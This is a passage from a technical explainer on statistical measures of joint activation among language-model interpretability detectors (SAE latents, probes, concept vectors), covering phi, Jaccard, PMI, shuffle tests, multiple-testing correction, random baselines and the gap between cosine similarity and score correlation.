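| A on | 130 | 170 | 300 |
| A off | 170 | 530 | 700 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If the detectors were independent, both would be on in about 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 90 prompts, but both are on in 130. The standard measures express this excess in different ways.

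The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, before any threshold:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It suits probes and concept vectors, whose scores vary from text to text. SAE latents are zero on almost every text, so a few texts can determine the result. If two latents are zero on 999 of 1,000 prompts and both are active on the remaining one, $r$ is exactly 1.

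The phi coefficient is the same quantity for on/off values. With $n$ prompts, of which $n_A$ have A on, $n_B$ have B on and $n_{AB}$ have both,

$$\phi = \frac{n\,n_{AB} - n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A(n-n_A)\,n_B(n-n_B)}} = \frac{130{,}000 - 90{,}000}{210{,}000} \approx 0.19$$

Phi can reach 1 only if both detectors are on equally often, so it is a poor guide when one is much rarer than the other. If A is on in 10 prompts and B in 300, and B is on every time A is, phi is only 0.15. Phi also stays close to zero when two rare detectors are negatively associated. If each is on in 1% of prompts and they never coincide, phi is −0.01.

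The Jaccard index divides the prompts with both detectors on by the prompts with at least one on:

$$J = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A + n_B - n_{AB}} = \frac{130}{470} \approx 0.28$$

The Jaccard index ignores the 530 prompts where neither detector responded, and its chance value depends on how often each detector responds. A common test in ecology uses 0.33 as the chance value, but *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* points out that this is right only if each species is present at half of the sites. Judged against 0.33, the 0.28 in this example would suggest that medical topics and hedging occur together less often than expected by chance. The correct chance value for two detectors that each respond 30% of the time is 90/510, or 0.18.

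Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed frequency of both together with the frequency expected by chance, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)} = \log_2 \frac{0.13}{0.09} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information differs from this value because it averages such logarithms over all four cells of the table, weighted by how often each cell occurs. For these prompts it is only 0.025 bits, so anyone reporting "0.53 bits" has to specify which measure they mean.

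PMI is biased towards rare events. If two latents are each active on only one of 1,000 prompts, and it is the same prompt, their PMI is almost 10 bits. Normalised PMI divides by $-\log_2 p(A,B)$ so that the maximum is 1. It is 0.18 in the worked example, but 1 for the two latents that share their only prompt. If an SAE has 1,000 latents that are each active on one random prompt out of 1,000, about 500 pairs will share a prompt by chance, and all of them will have a normalised PMI of 1.

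The same sensitivity is useful for finding rare combinations. Jiang and colleagues added ten artificial texts to 990 from the Pile, some in Croatian with many emojis and others explaining the rules of baseball in slang. They scored pairs of latents by normalised PMI and kept those with high scores and dissimilar labels. The pairs they kept included the planted combinations. When they asked a language model to find correlations in the same texts, it found the planted ones only in some orderings of the texts.

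The following cases, each with 1,000 prompts, show how far the measures can disagree:

| Case | A on | B on | Both | Expected | Phi | Jaccard | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 300 | 300 | 130 | 90 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Rare A, always with B | 10 | 300 | 10 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.74 |
| One shared prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.97 |
| Uncommon, closely linked | 100 | 100 | 75 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 2.91 |
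| Frequent, never both off | 800 | 800 | 600 | 640 | −0.25 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Very frequent, independent | 900 | 900 | 810 | 810 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A Jaccard index of 0.60 appears for both a strong positive association and the most negative one possible at those frequencies. *CooccurrenceAffinity*, a paper on statistical software for ecologists, warns of this problem. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, argue that dependence on frequency makes Jaccard and two similar indices uninterpretable, and propose an index, α, that does not depend on frequency. Jaccard still has one good use, finding near-duplicates among latents that respond to only a few texts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), a study of image models, treats a value above 0.5 as a sign that two related latents may be redundant.

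Very frequent latents need separate attention. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many of them come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents for the two ends of one line. If each latent is active on 40% of tokens and the two are never active together, phi is −0.67, a large correlation between two halves of a single measurement. Subtracting one latent's activation from the other's gives one score for the whole line.

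Adding irrelevant prompts changes most of these numbers, even though the model stays the same. In the worked example, adding 1,000 prompts on which neither detector responds raises phi from 0.19 to 0.33 and PMI from 0.53 to 1.53 bits, while Jaccard stays at 0.28. It is therefore good practice to publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate phi, Jaccard or PMI and see how many prompts triggered neither detector.

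### Clusters of latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Clarke and colleagues applied these measures to whole SAEs for a 2024 summer research program. They wanted to know whether latents respond independently, as people assume when they interpret each latent alone. They used SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, including seven for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with different widths, from 768 to 49,152 latents.

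They counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same token, in one case over about two million tokens. In GPT-2 Small, they counted a latent as active only above a strength of 1.5, to reduce noise. They converted the counts to Jaccard indices because a few latents were active on very many tokens and would have dominated the raw counts. They then drew a graph linking every two latents that had been active together, with each link weighted by the Jaccard index. Almost all the latents were connected, mostly by weak links. They therefore removed the weakest links, raising the cutoff until the largest connected group had no more than 200 latents. This left most latents isolated and the rest in small clusters.

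If two latents were independent, they would be active together at a rate of $p(i)\,p(j)$, the product of their frequencies. Some pairs were active together more often than this, and many less often. Pairs well above this rate were less common in wider SAEs, and the clusters were fewer and smaller. Clarke and colleagues conclude that dependence between latents is mainly a problem of small SAEs.

Part of the trend with width is arithmetic. In the wider SAEs for GPT-2 Small, about 30 latents were active on a typical token. Thirty latents form 435 pairs at any width, but an SAE with 768 latents has about 295,000 possible pairs and one with 49,152 has 1.2 billion. The average rate per pair would fall about 4,000-fold even if latents grouped together equally strongly at both widths. The comparison with $p(i)\,p(j)$ accounts for this, but the cluster sizes are harder to interpret because the cap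 of 200 gives every SAE its own cutoff. The product also gives only the expected count, not how much the count would vary by chance.

Clarke and colleagues inspected individual clusters and interpreted many of them as composition, in which latents combine to express something that none of them expresses alone. One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "of" in phrases about amounts, with latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of". When "some of" and "all of" are active together, the text tends to contain "most of" or "many of", and the more strongly "all of" is active relative to "some of", the closer the phrase comes to "almost all of". In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, seven latents respond to the seven days of the week. On its own, an eighth looks like a second "Tuesday" latent, but when it is active with any of the others, it indicates that the day's name has no space before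 it.

Clarke and colleagues interpret other clusters as reflecting ambiguity. Five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small respond to different uses of "how", such as degree ("how difficult this issue is") and question ("how did you guys meet?"). When a phrase could be either, such as "how I train you", several of them are moderately active. They suggest that such mixtures could measure the model's uncertainty about a word's meaning. A simpler explanation would also fit, since an activation halfway between two of the SAE's directions will partly activate both latents, whether or not later layers treat the two meanings as alternatives.

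Clarke and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with composition. A small SAE might have room only for "red" and "circle", where a larger one has a latent for "red circle". The two latents would then be active together because of the SAE's size, not because the model builds the concept from parts. The researchers expect these clusters to shrink in wider SAEs, whereas clusters due to ambiguity might persist or even grow. Their examples show that such clusters exist but not how common they are, because they searched for clusters that made sense, and those in Gemma 2 2B were generally harder to interpret.

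If two latents don't cluster together, that is only weak evidence that they are unrelated. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, latents for the words "two" to "ten" formed a cluster, but the latent for "one" was not in it. Its direction was the closest of all to that of a probe for number words, yet it was rarely active with the others. Clarke and colleagues suspect that feature absorption is the cause.

### Tokens in one document are not independent

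A count over 100,000 tokens provides less evidence than its size suggests, because nearby tokens tend to share a topic. If a document is about medicine at its tenth token, it is probably still about medicine at its eleventh, so the eleventh adds little evidence. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, describe the same problem in brain scans, where successive measurements resemble each other and the usual standard errors are wrong.

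The loss is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose that a collection has documents of $m$ tokens, and that any two tokens of the same document have a correlation of $\rho_A$ in detector A's scores and $\rho_B$ in detector B's. If A and B are in fact unrelated, the chance variation in their measured correlation is as large as with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

independent tokens. The two correlations appear as a product because a second token repeats the evidence about A *and* B only to the extent that both persist. With 200 documents of 500 tokens and a within-document correlation of 0.2 for both detectors, the denominator is 1 + 499 × 0.04 = 20.96, and the 100,000 tokens are worth about 4,800.

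That changes the conclusion for small correlations. The standard error of a zero correlation is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.003 for 100,000 tokens and 0.014 for 4,800. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore three standard errors from zero by the naive count of 100,000, but less than one by the correct count of 4,800. If both detectors gave the same score to every token of a document, the effective sample size would be only 200, the number of documents. Topic detectors, and the frequent latents that Sun and colleagues found to stay active over long stretches of text, are closer to this extreme than a latent for a single word is.

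Real documents vary in length, and tokens resemble each other less the farther apart they are, so a shuffling test is more reliable than the formula. The ordinary shuffling test, called a permutation test, scrambles one detector's scores many times and checks how often the scrambled data correlate as strongly as the real data. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, explain that this test fails here because scrambling the order within a series destroys the resemblance between neighbours. The scrambled correlations are then too close to zero, which makes the real one look exceptional when it is not. With many separate series, they write, a valid test compares correlations within a series to correlations between series.

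For documents of equal length, the test has four steps:

1. Compute the correlation between A and B over all tokens.
2. Keep A's scores where they are, and give each document the B scores of another document, in their original order.
3. Recompute the correlation, and repeat with new random assignments, for example 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles, $N_{\ge}$, with a correlation at least as strong as the real one. The p-value is $(N_{\ge} + 1)/(999 + 1)$.

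This test also controls for position, because every score keeps its place within a document. Sun and colleagues found latents that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Two latents that respond to the opening of every text would correlate just as strongly after the shuffle, so their correlation would not count as evidence of a link.

If document lengths vary, researchers can restrict swaps of scores to documents of similar length. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses length-matched shuffles to measure persistence, which is how much more often a latent is active in two neighbouring chunks of one document than in two chunks from different documents. Researchers can use the same measurement to check how strongly a detector's scores in neighbouring chunks depend on each other before testing that detector against another.

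Prompts can depend on one another too. If the 1,000 prompts in the worked example came from 50 templates, prompts from the same template are like tokens from one document, so the shuffle should move them as a group. Near-duplicate prompts and questions about the same article should also move together.

Yuan and Shou's own test works when there is only one long text, such as a novel, and nothing to swap. It removes $r$ tokens from each end of A's scores and slides B's scores along by up to $r$ places in either direction. If $B$ is the number of positions, including the real one, at which the correlation is at least as strong as in the real alignment, then the p-value is $u = B/(r+1)$. The divisor is $r+1$ rather than the full $2r+1$ positions because neighbouring shifts are nearly identical and don't count as separate trials. The test requires at least one of the two series to be stationary,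 which roughly means that its statistical behaviour stays the same throughout. A text that moves from one subject to another may not meet this requirement.

### Testing 134 million pairs

An SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs. If no two latents were related and a researcher accepted every pair with a p-value below 0.05, about 6.7 million pairs would pass.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a p-value limit of about 4 in 10 billion. In the worked example, the count is forty prompts above expectation, or six standard deviations, and the standard chi-square test gives a p-value of 1.7 in a billion. That would be overwhelming evidence if this were the only pair tested, but it is above the limit for 134 million pairs.

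False-discovery control sets a different goal, which is to limit the expected share of false pairs among those accepted. In the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, one sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share, for example 5%. All pairs up to that rank are accepted discoveries. The worked example would pass if at least four other pairs had smaller p-values, because the limit at rank 5 is 1.9 in a billion. Someone who accepts 10,000 pairs in this way should still expect that up to about 500 of them are false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but pairs that share a latent are dependent in complicated ways. A cautious version that holds under any dependence divides the limit by about 19 for this number of pairs.

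Shuffling cannot produce such small p-values directly, since 999 shuffles give 0.001 at best. A practical solution is to split the documents into two halves, screen all pairs on the first half with a quick approximate test, and run the document shuffle on the second half only for the pairs that pass. The screen also leaves out latents that are active in too few documents to support a conclusion. If 5,000 pairs pass, the Bonferroni limit is 1 in 100,000, which about 100,000 shuffles per pair can reach.

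The second half also gives a less biased estimate of each correlation's size. Pairs that stand out among millions do so partly by luck, so their correlations will usually be smaller in new texts. Size matters because with enough text even a phi of 0.005 is statistically significant, and few conclusions depend on a correlation that weak. The split has to keep each document whole and put near-duplicates in the same half.

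Testing a correlation on new texts from the same collection won't show that it comes from a faulty detector, which will repeat its errors, or from the collection's sources. Jiang and colleagues checked their pairs with a different detector. They had a language model read a subset of the texts and judge whether each of the two concepts was present, then recomputed the normalised PMI. The pairs their method selected generally scored higher than those from two alternatives, one of which was to ask a language model to propose correlations directly.

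### Untrained models and random latents

A correlation can pass all of these tests without depending on anything the model has learned. Some words occur together in text, so detectors for them will correlate in any system that preserves information about its input words. Measuring the correlation in an untrained model shows how much of it arises this way.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model described each latent and used the description to identify the tokens that activate it. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. As a control,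 the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the descriptions then did little better than guessing.

Latents in the random copies tended to respond to one token or a few, in late layers as much as in early ones, while latents in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. So a random network keeps enough information about its input words for an SAE to find word detectors. If "aspirin" and "dose" often appear in the same passages, latents for these two words will be jointly active even in a model that has learned nothing about medicine.

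Probes can be compared directly by training the same two probes, with the same labelled examples, on the activations of a randomised copy of the model and measuring their correlation on the same prompts. If phi is 0.19 in the trained model and 0.17 in the copy, the text explains nearly all of the correlation. Latents from two SAEs don't correspond one to one, so they have to be compared by totals, such as the number of pairs with a phi above 0.2.

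Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. One version fixed the latents' directions at random values, another let the directions move only slightly from a random start, and a third fixed the weights that determine which texts activate each latent. On activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts. The third version is the most useful for testing joint activation. If its latents form as many correlated pairs as those of the trained SAE, the pairs are not evidence that training found meaningful units.

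A baseline for rarity takes even less computation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* compares latents from two SAEs and counts a latent as new if its Jaccard index with every latent of the other SAE is below 0.1. For the baseline, the paper replaces each latent's set of active tokens with 20 random sets of the same size. Random sets matched in size to rare latents' sets also routinely fall below 0.1, so part of the apparent novelty is due only to rarity.

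### What noisy detectors do to a correlation

Random baselines guard against mistaking chance joint activation for a real correlation. Imperfect detectors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, because errors that are independent of each other pull the measured value towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation.

Suppose the counts in the worked example, which give a phi of 0.19, describe the concepts themselves, as a careful human reader would label them. Suppose also that each detector finds 80% of the cases of its concept and wrongly responds to 10% of the other prompts. Each detector is then on in 310 prompts, close to the true 300, but both are on in only 116, against 96 expected by chance, so phi falls to 0.09. The errors have halved the correlation, and establishing it with the same confidence would take more than four times as many prompts.

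Attenuation makes it risky to compare pairs. If "medical topic" correlates at 0.19 with hedging and at 0.09 with politeness, the second link may be weaker, or the politeness detector may be worse. Researchers can correct for detector errors if they know the error rates from labelled texts. In this example, each detector's hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by 0.7, so dividing the measured covariance by 0.7 × 0.7 recovers the true one.

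The correction assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, which is often false. For example, the phrase "We are given" might set off the detectors for two unrelated concepts. If the concepts and the phrase occur independently, with each concept in 10% of prompts and the phrase in 5%, phi is 0.31 even when the detectors make no other errors, and correcting for attenuation would increase it.

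## Comparing joint activation with the angle between concept directions

Every probe, concept vector and latent has a direction in activation space, so researchers can compare two detectors without running any prompts, usually by computing the cosine similarity of their directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that for latents this takes only the SAE's weights. That makes it easier than counting joint activation over millions of tokens. The correlation between two detectors' scores depends on the prompts as well as the directions, so it can differ between two collections of texts while the cosine stays the same.

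### The correlation of two linear scores

Suppose that two detectors with directions $u$ and $v$ give an activation $h$ the scores $u^\top h$ and $v^\top h$. Let $\bar h$ be the mean activation over the prompts and $S$ the covariance matrix, which lists how each entry of the activation varies with every other entry. The covariance of the two scores is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u^\top (h-\bar h)(h-\bar h)^\top v\right] = u^\top S\, v$$

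Putting $u$ in both places gives the variance of the first score, $u^\top S u$, and the second works the same way. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, shown here beside the cosine:

$$r = \frac{u^\top S\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top S u \;\cdot\; v^\top S v}} \qquad\qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\sqrt{u^\top u \;\cdot\; v^\top v}}$$

If $S$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that all entries have the same variance and no two covary, the multiple cancels and the formulas agree. For any other $S$, the formulas disagree for some directions.

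Two small examples show how far apart they can be. In both, the activation has only two entries, each with a variance of 1. First, let the entries have a covariance of 0.6, and let each detector read one of them, so that $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. The directions are at right angles, but the scores correlate at 0.6. Now let the covariance be −0.75, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The cosine is 0.6, but

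$$u^\top S v = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.75) = 0$$

and the scores do not correlate at all. The overlap between the directions makes the scores rise together, and the negative covariance cancels this exactly.

Real activations are far from the simple case. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reviews evidence that activations cluster in a narrow cone and that a few dimensions have far more variance than the rest, often in connection with token frequency. One such dimension is enough to make nearly perpendicular detectors correlate. For example, if activations have three entries that do not covary, with variances of 1, 1 and 100, the directions $(0.995, 0, 0.1)$ and $(0, 0.995, 0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.01, but their scores correlate at 0.50. The third entry holds only 1% of each direction's squared length but accounts for half the variance of each score.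 If a whole set of nearly perpendicular detectors correlates, it is worth removing the few directions of largest variance from the activations and measuring again.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

Whitening changes coordinates so that the covariance of the activations is the identity matrix. The new activation is $\tilde h = S^{-1/2}(h - \bar h)$. A detector with direction $u$ gives the same scores, up to an additive constant, if we replace $u$ with $S^{1/2}u$. The cosine between two directions transformed this way is exactly the correlation $r$, so whitening turns the correlation into an angle but adds no information about it.

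There is a trap here. A concept vector that someone adds to an activation has to change in the same way as the activation itself, so it becomes $S^{-1/2}v$, with the inverse matrix. The cosine between two added vectors after whitening therefore uses $S^{-1}$ where the correlation uses $S$, and the results can be very different:

| Example | Cosine | Correlation of scores | Whitened cosine of added vectors |
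|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles, covariance 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Overlapping, covariance −0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Shared entry of high variance | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Anyone who reports a "whitened cosine" should say which of the two transformations it uses.

The best-known measure with an inverse matrix is the causal inner product, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Acharya and colleagues give it as

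$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{V}E^\top E + \lambda I$$

where $E$ is the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. $\Sigma$ comes from the model's vocabulary, and no prompt enters the calculation. The causal inner product therefore cannot measure how two scores vary together over a set of texts.

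"Causal" has a narrow meaning in "causal inner product". Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can change in the model's output without the other. For example, "king" can become "queen" (a change of gender), French "roi" (a change of language), or "reine" (both). They chose the inner product so that separable concepts are at right angles. Separability concerns which combinations of changes are possible in the output, so one separable concept may still influence another during the computation. Medical topic and hedged wording are separable, since a text can have either without the other, but a stronger medical component could still produce more hedging. The inner product is also symmetric in $u$ and $v$, so it cannot distinguish "medical topics cause hedging" from the reverse.

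Acharya and colleagues tested whether this geometry helps transfer concepts from one language to another. They used 17 models from five families, four pairs of languages, and 27 concepts taken from word pairs, such as male and female. In the plain method, they found the rotation that best aligned the two languages' representations, applied it to a concept vector from the first language, and measured the cosine between the rotated vector and the real one in the second language. In the other method, they whitened both spaces with $\Sigma$ before finding the rotation. As a control, they repeated the whitening with matrices that had the same eigenvalues as $\Sigma$ (the variances along its main axes) but random axes.

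Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, the real matrices beat the plain method in 50.3% of cases and the fake ones did so in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from spectral regularisation, in which whitening damps high-variance directions regardless of what they represent.

The result is weaker evidence against the causal inner product than it may seem. Whitening did better about half the time, with either the right axes or random ones, so there was hardly any benefit to attribute to the right axes. The experiment also tested the transfer of simple word-level concepts, not whether separable concepts are at right angles. The control is useful beyond this experiment, because a researcher who finds an interesting pattern of angles under this inner product can recompute the angles with random axes and check whether the pattern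 remains.

### Latents that share a direction but not their texts

The formula for $r$ doesn't apply to SAE latents, because a latent's score is not a projection on its own direction. The encoder weights $W_e$ and the rule that keeps only a few latents active determine when a latent responds, while its direction is a column of the decoder $W_d$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE may learn the right decoder direction while the matching latent almost never becomes active, because other latents are selected instead. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that encoder weights function as gates and that only decoder cosines are suitable for finding redundant latents. That is reasonable if "redundant" means adding the same thing to the reconstruction, but decoder cosines don't show whether the latents respond to the same texts.

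Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the angle between two latents' directions does not constrain how often the latents are active together, or vice versa, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. For example, an SAE might split "medical topic" into one latent for English texts and one for French texts, both with the same direction. Their cosine is 1, but they are never active together. Two latents can also have perpendicular directions and be active on exactly the same tokens.

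Their measure of joint activation is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}$$

where $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the strengths of the two latents. It resembles a Pearson correlation but doesn't subtract the means, so unrelated latents do not score zero. Two independent latents that are each active on 30% of tokens, always at strength 1, have a $\rho$ of 0.3 and a phi of 0. Readers should check which kind of measure a paper uses before comparing its values with others.

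Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares how removing each latent changes the model's output. If the output depends linearly on the activation, this similarity is $\rho$ times the cosine between the two directions after the model has mapped them to the output. Two latents then have similar effects only if they are active together and their directions point the same way at the output. Later layers can map perpendicular directions to the same output, so two latents can have identical effects even if their decoder cosine is 0.

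Here too, "causal" is used narrowly, since two latents with similar effects on the output need not affect each other. The cosine between a latent in an early layer and one in a later layer is no better evidence that the first influences the second. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* points out that two early latents can jointly activate a later one even when each has a low cosine with it.

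### Clusters of latents compared by two methods

In trained SAEs, the directions of latents are related to their joint activation, although in principle the two can differ completely. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) measured this relation in *The Geometry of Concepts*, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model and cut them into passages of 256 tokens, with at most four passages per document. They counted a latent as active if its activation was above 1, and two latents as jointly active if both were active anywhere in the same passage. The result therefore concerns shared topics or kinds of document, not shared tokens.

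They used the counts to compute five scores for each pair of latents: phi, the Jaccard index, the Dice coefficient, the overlap coefficient and the simple matching coefficient. Dice divides the joint count by the average of the two separate counts, and overlap divides it by the smaller one. Simple matching is the share of passages on which the two latents are both on or both off. In the previous section's example of 1,000 prompts, Dice and overlap are both 0.43 and simple matching is 0.66. Simple matching is a poor choice for rare latents, because two independent latents that are each on in 1% of passages match on 98% of them.

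Li and colleagues used each set of scores to group the latents with spectral clustering, which puts items with high mutual scores into the same group. The clustering had no information about the latents' directions. When they asked for two groups, one contained latents mostly active on code and mathematics, and the other contained latents for English prose. When they asked for three, the prose group split into one part for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. All five scores produced the code and mathematics group. The groups occupied different regions in a two-dimensional map of the latents' directions.

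Li and colleagues used two tests to check whether this was more than a visual impression. First, they clustered the latents again, this time by the cosines of their decoder directions, and calculated the adjusted mutual information between the two clusterings, which is 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance and 1 if they are identical. They compared it with the values after randomly shuffling the cosine-based labels. Second, they trained a classifier on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's joint-activation group from its direction, tested it on the other 20%, and compared its accuracy with that for random directions. Phi gave the closest match in both tests, 954 standard deviations above the baseline in the first and 74 in the second.

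Such figures rule out chance, but they are a poor measure of how closely the two clusterings agree. The first test uses the standard deviation of the shuffled results, which hardly vary with 16,000 latents. Suppose that each method makes two groups of equal size. By the usual large-sample approximation, the agreement would be 954 standard deviations above chance if 64% of the latents were in matching groups, rather than the 50% expected by chance. The adjusted mutual information would be only about 0.06. With four times as many latents, the same 64% would be almost 4,000 standard deviations above chance. The adjusted mutual information and the classifier's accuracy, which Li and colleagues also plot, are therefore better measures of the strength of the relation.

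Both tests reject only the hypothesis that joint activation and direction are unrelated. A division between code and prose could be enough to reject it, even if cosine similarity did not predict which latents *within* the code group are active together. Li and colleagues have some evidence at this finer level. Latents correlated more strongly with their nearest neighbours by cosine than with randomly chosen latents, though the difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12.

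These results don't show why the structure exists. Part of it could come from the SAE, since feature hedging tilts a latent's direction towards concepts that often occur with its own. An SAE trained on a randomised copy of Gemma would be a useful baseline here too.

### Concept vectors that are nearly parallel

At least one study has directly estimated how strongly joint activation is related to the angle between concept vectors. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the 171 emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues in Gemma 2 27B, following their recipe with newly generated stories. He compared the cosine of each pair of vectors with how strongly their scores rose together, token by token, in natural text. The two measures correlated at 0.907 across the pairs.

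This is a close match, but arithmetic alone predicts much of it. Imagine rotating all the vectors together at random, so that every cosine stays the same but the directions no longer have anything to do with emotion. For two vectors of length 1, the expected covariance of the scores is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr} S}{d}\; u^\top v$$

or the cosine times the average variance of the activation's $d$ entries. Even meaningless directions will therefore tend to correlate in proportion to their cosines, the more so the more evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions. It would be informative to compare 0.907 with the value for rotated vectors. Hollowell also used only the documents on which the vectors were most active, and the match on ordinary text could be different.

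Some concept vectors are so close that they may not represent distinct concepts. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story had a counterpart for the opposite side with the same premise and characters, so that subtracting the mean activations would cancel most of what was unrelated to the concept.

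In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy, 0.887 with emotional availability and 0.850 with care. Its median cosine with all 1,035 other vectors is 0.163. No gap in these cosines separates near-synonyms of warmth from concepts that are merely related to it.

A cosine of 0.943 is an angle of 19 degrees, but two estimates of the *same* direction from different stories would also differ by some angle. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore split each concept's stories into two halves and built a vector from each. The angle between these vectors measures how much the choice of stories affects the estimate. They corrected this angle for the size of the full set and compared it with the angle to the nearest other concept, which they also measured across halves so that noise common to both vectors could not make them look more alike. For every concept in all three models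 they tested, the sine of the angle to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the sine of the corrected angle between halves.

For a typical concept, the vectors computed from the two halves of the stories have a cosine of about 0.994, and the sine of the angle between them is 0.11. The sine of the angle between the warmth and empathy vectors is 0.33, three times as large, so more stories of the same kind would not make those two vectors coincide.

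But agreement between halves doesn't show that the model distinguishes the two concepts, since a consistent difference in the stories' vocabulary would appear in both halves. In another experiment, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten pairs of opposites and replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns. Eight of the ten new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. This suggests the vectors depend on more than a few distinctive words. But the largest of these changes are about as large as the difference between the warmth and empathy vectors, so vocabulary might account for that difference.

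The vectors also depend on which of two language models wrote the stories. Vectors for the same concept, computed separately from each model's stories, had a median cosine of about 0.87, lower than the cosine between the warmth and empathy vectors. The full set includes stories from both models, so vectors from random halves of it can agree closely despite this dependence. A model's writing style would make the warmth and empathy vectors differ only if it affected the two concepts differently.

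When two vectors are this close, their scores correlate mostly because they measure nearly the same thing, and adding one vector to an activation immediately raises the other's score. To study what is specific to empathy, one can subtract the part of its vector that lies along warmth. This leaves 11% of the vector's squared length, and the remainder needs its own check on labelled texts before it is correlated with anything else.

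### Relations that a single cosine misses

A cosine near zero can be as misleading as one near 1. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of concepts that are far apart in activation space but related in meaning. One set had 18 expressions for states of water, such as "ice", "steam" and "boiling water", and the other had temperatures in degrees Celsius. They built a vector for each concept in Gemma 2 2B, making sure the texts about water contained no numerical temperatures and the texts about temperatures contained none of the water words.

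Cowley and colleagues then compared differences between vectors, which they call moves. For example, the move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. They measured the cosine distance between every pair of moves within each set. If the move from icy to boiling water is closer to the move from cold to hot water than to the move from cool to warm water, the same should hold for the corresponding numbers. The rank correlation between the two lists of distances was 0.62. When they shuffled which temperature belonged to which expression, the correlation averaged 0.31, because moves that share an endpoint resemble each other under any labelling. The 95th percentile of the shuffled correlations was 0.41, below the real value.

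The corresponding directions in the two sets were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.07, and "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 most active SAE latents. So measuring the cosine between matching directions or counting shared latents would not reveal that the two sets have a similar internal arrangement.

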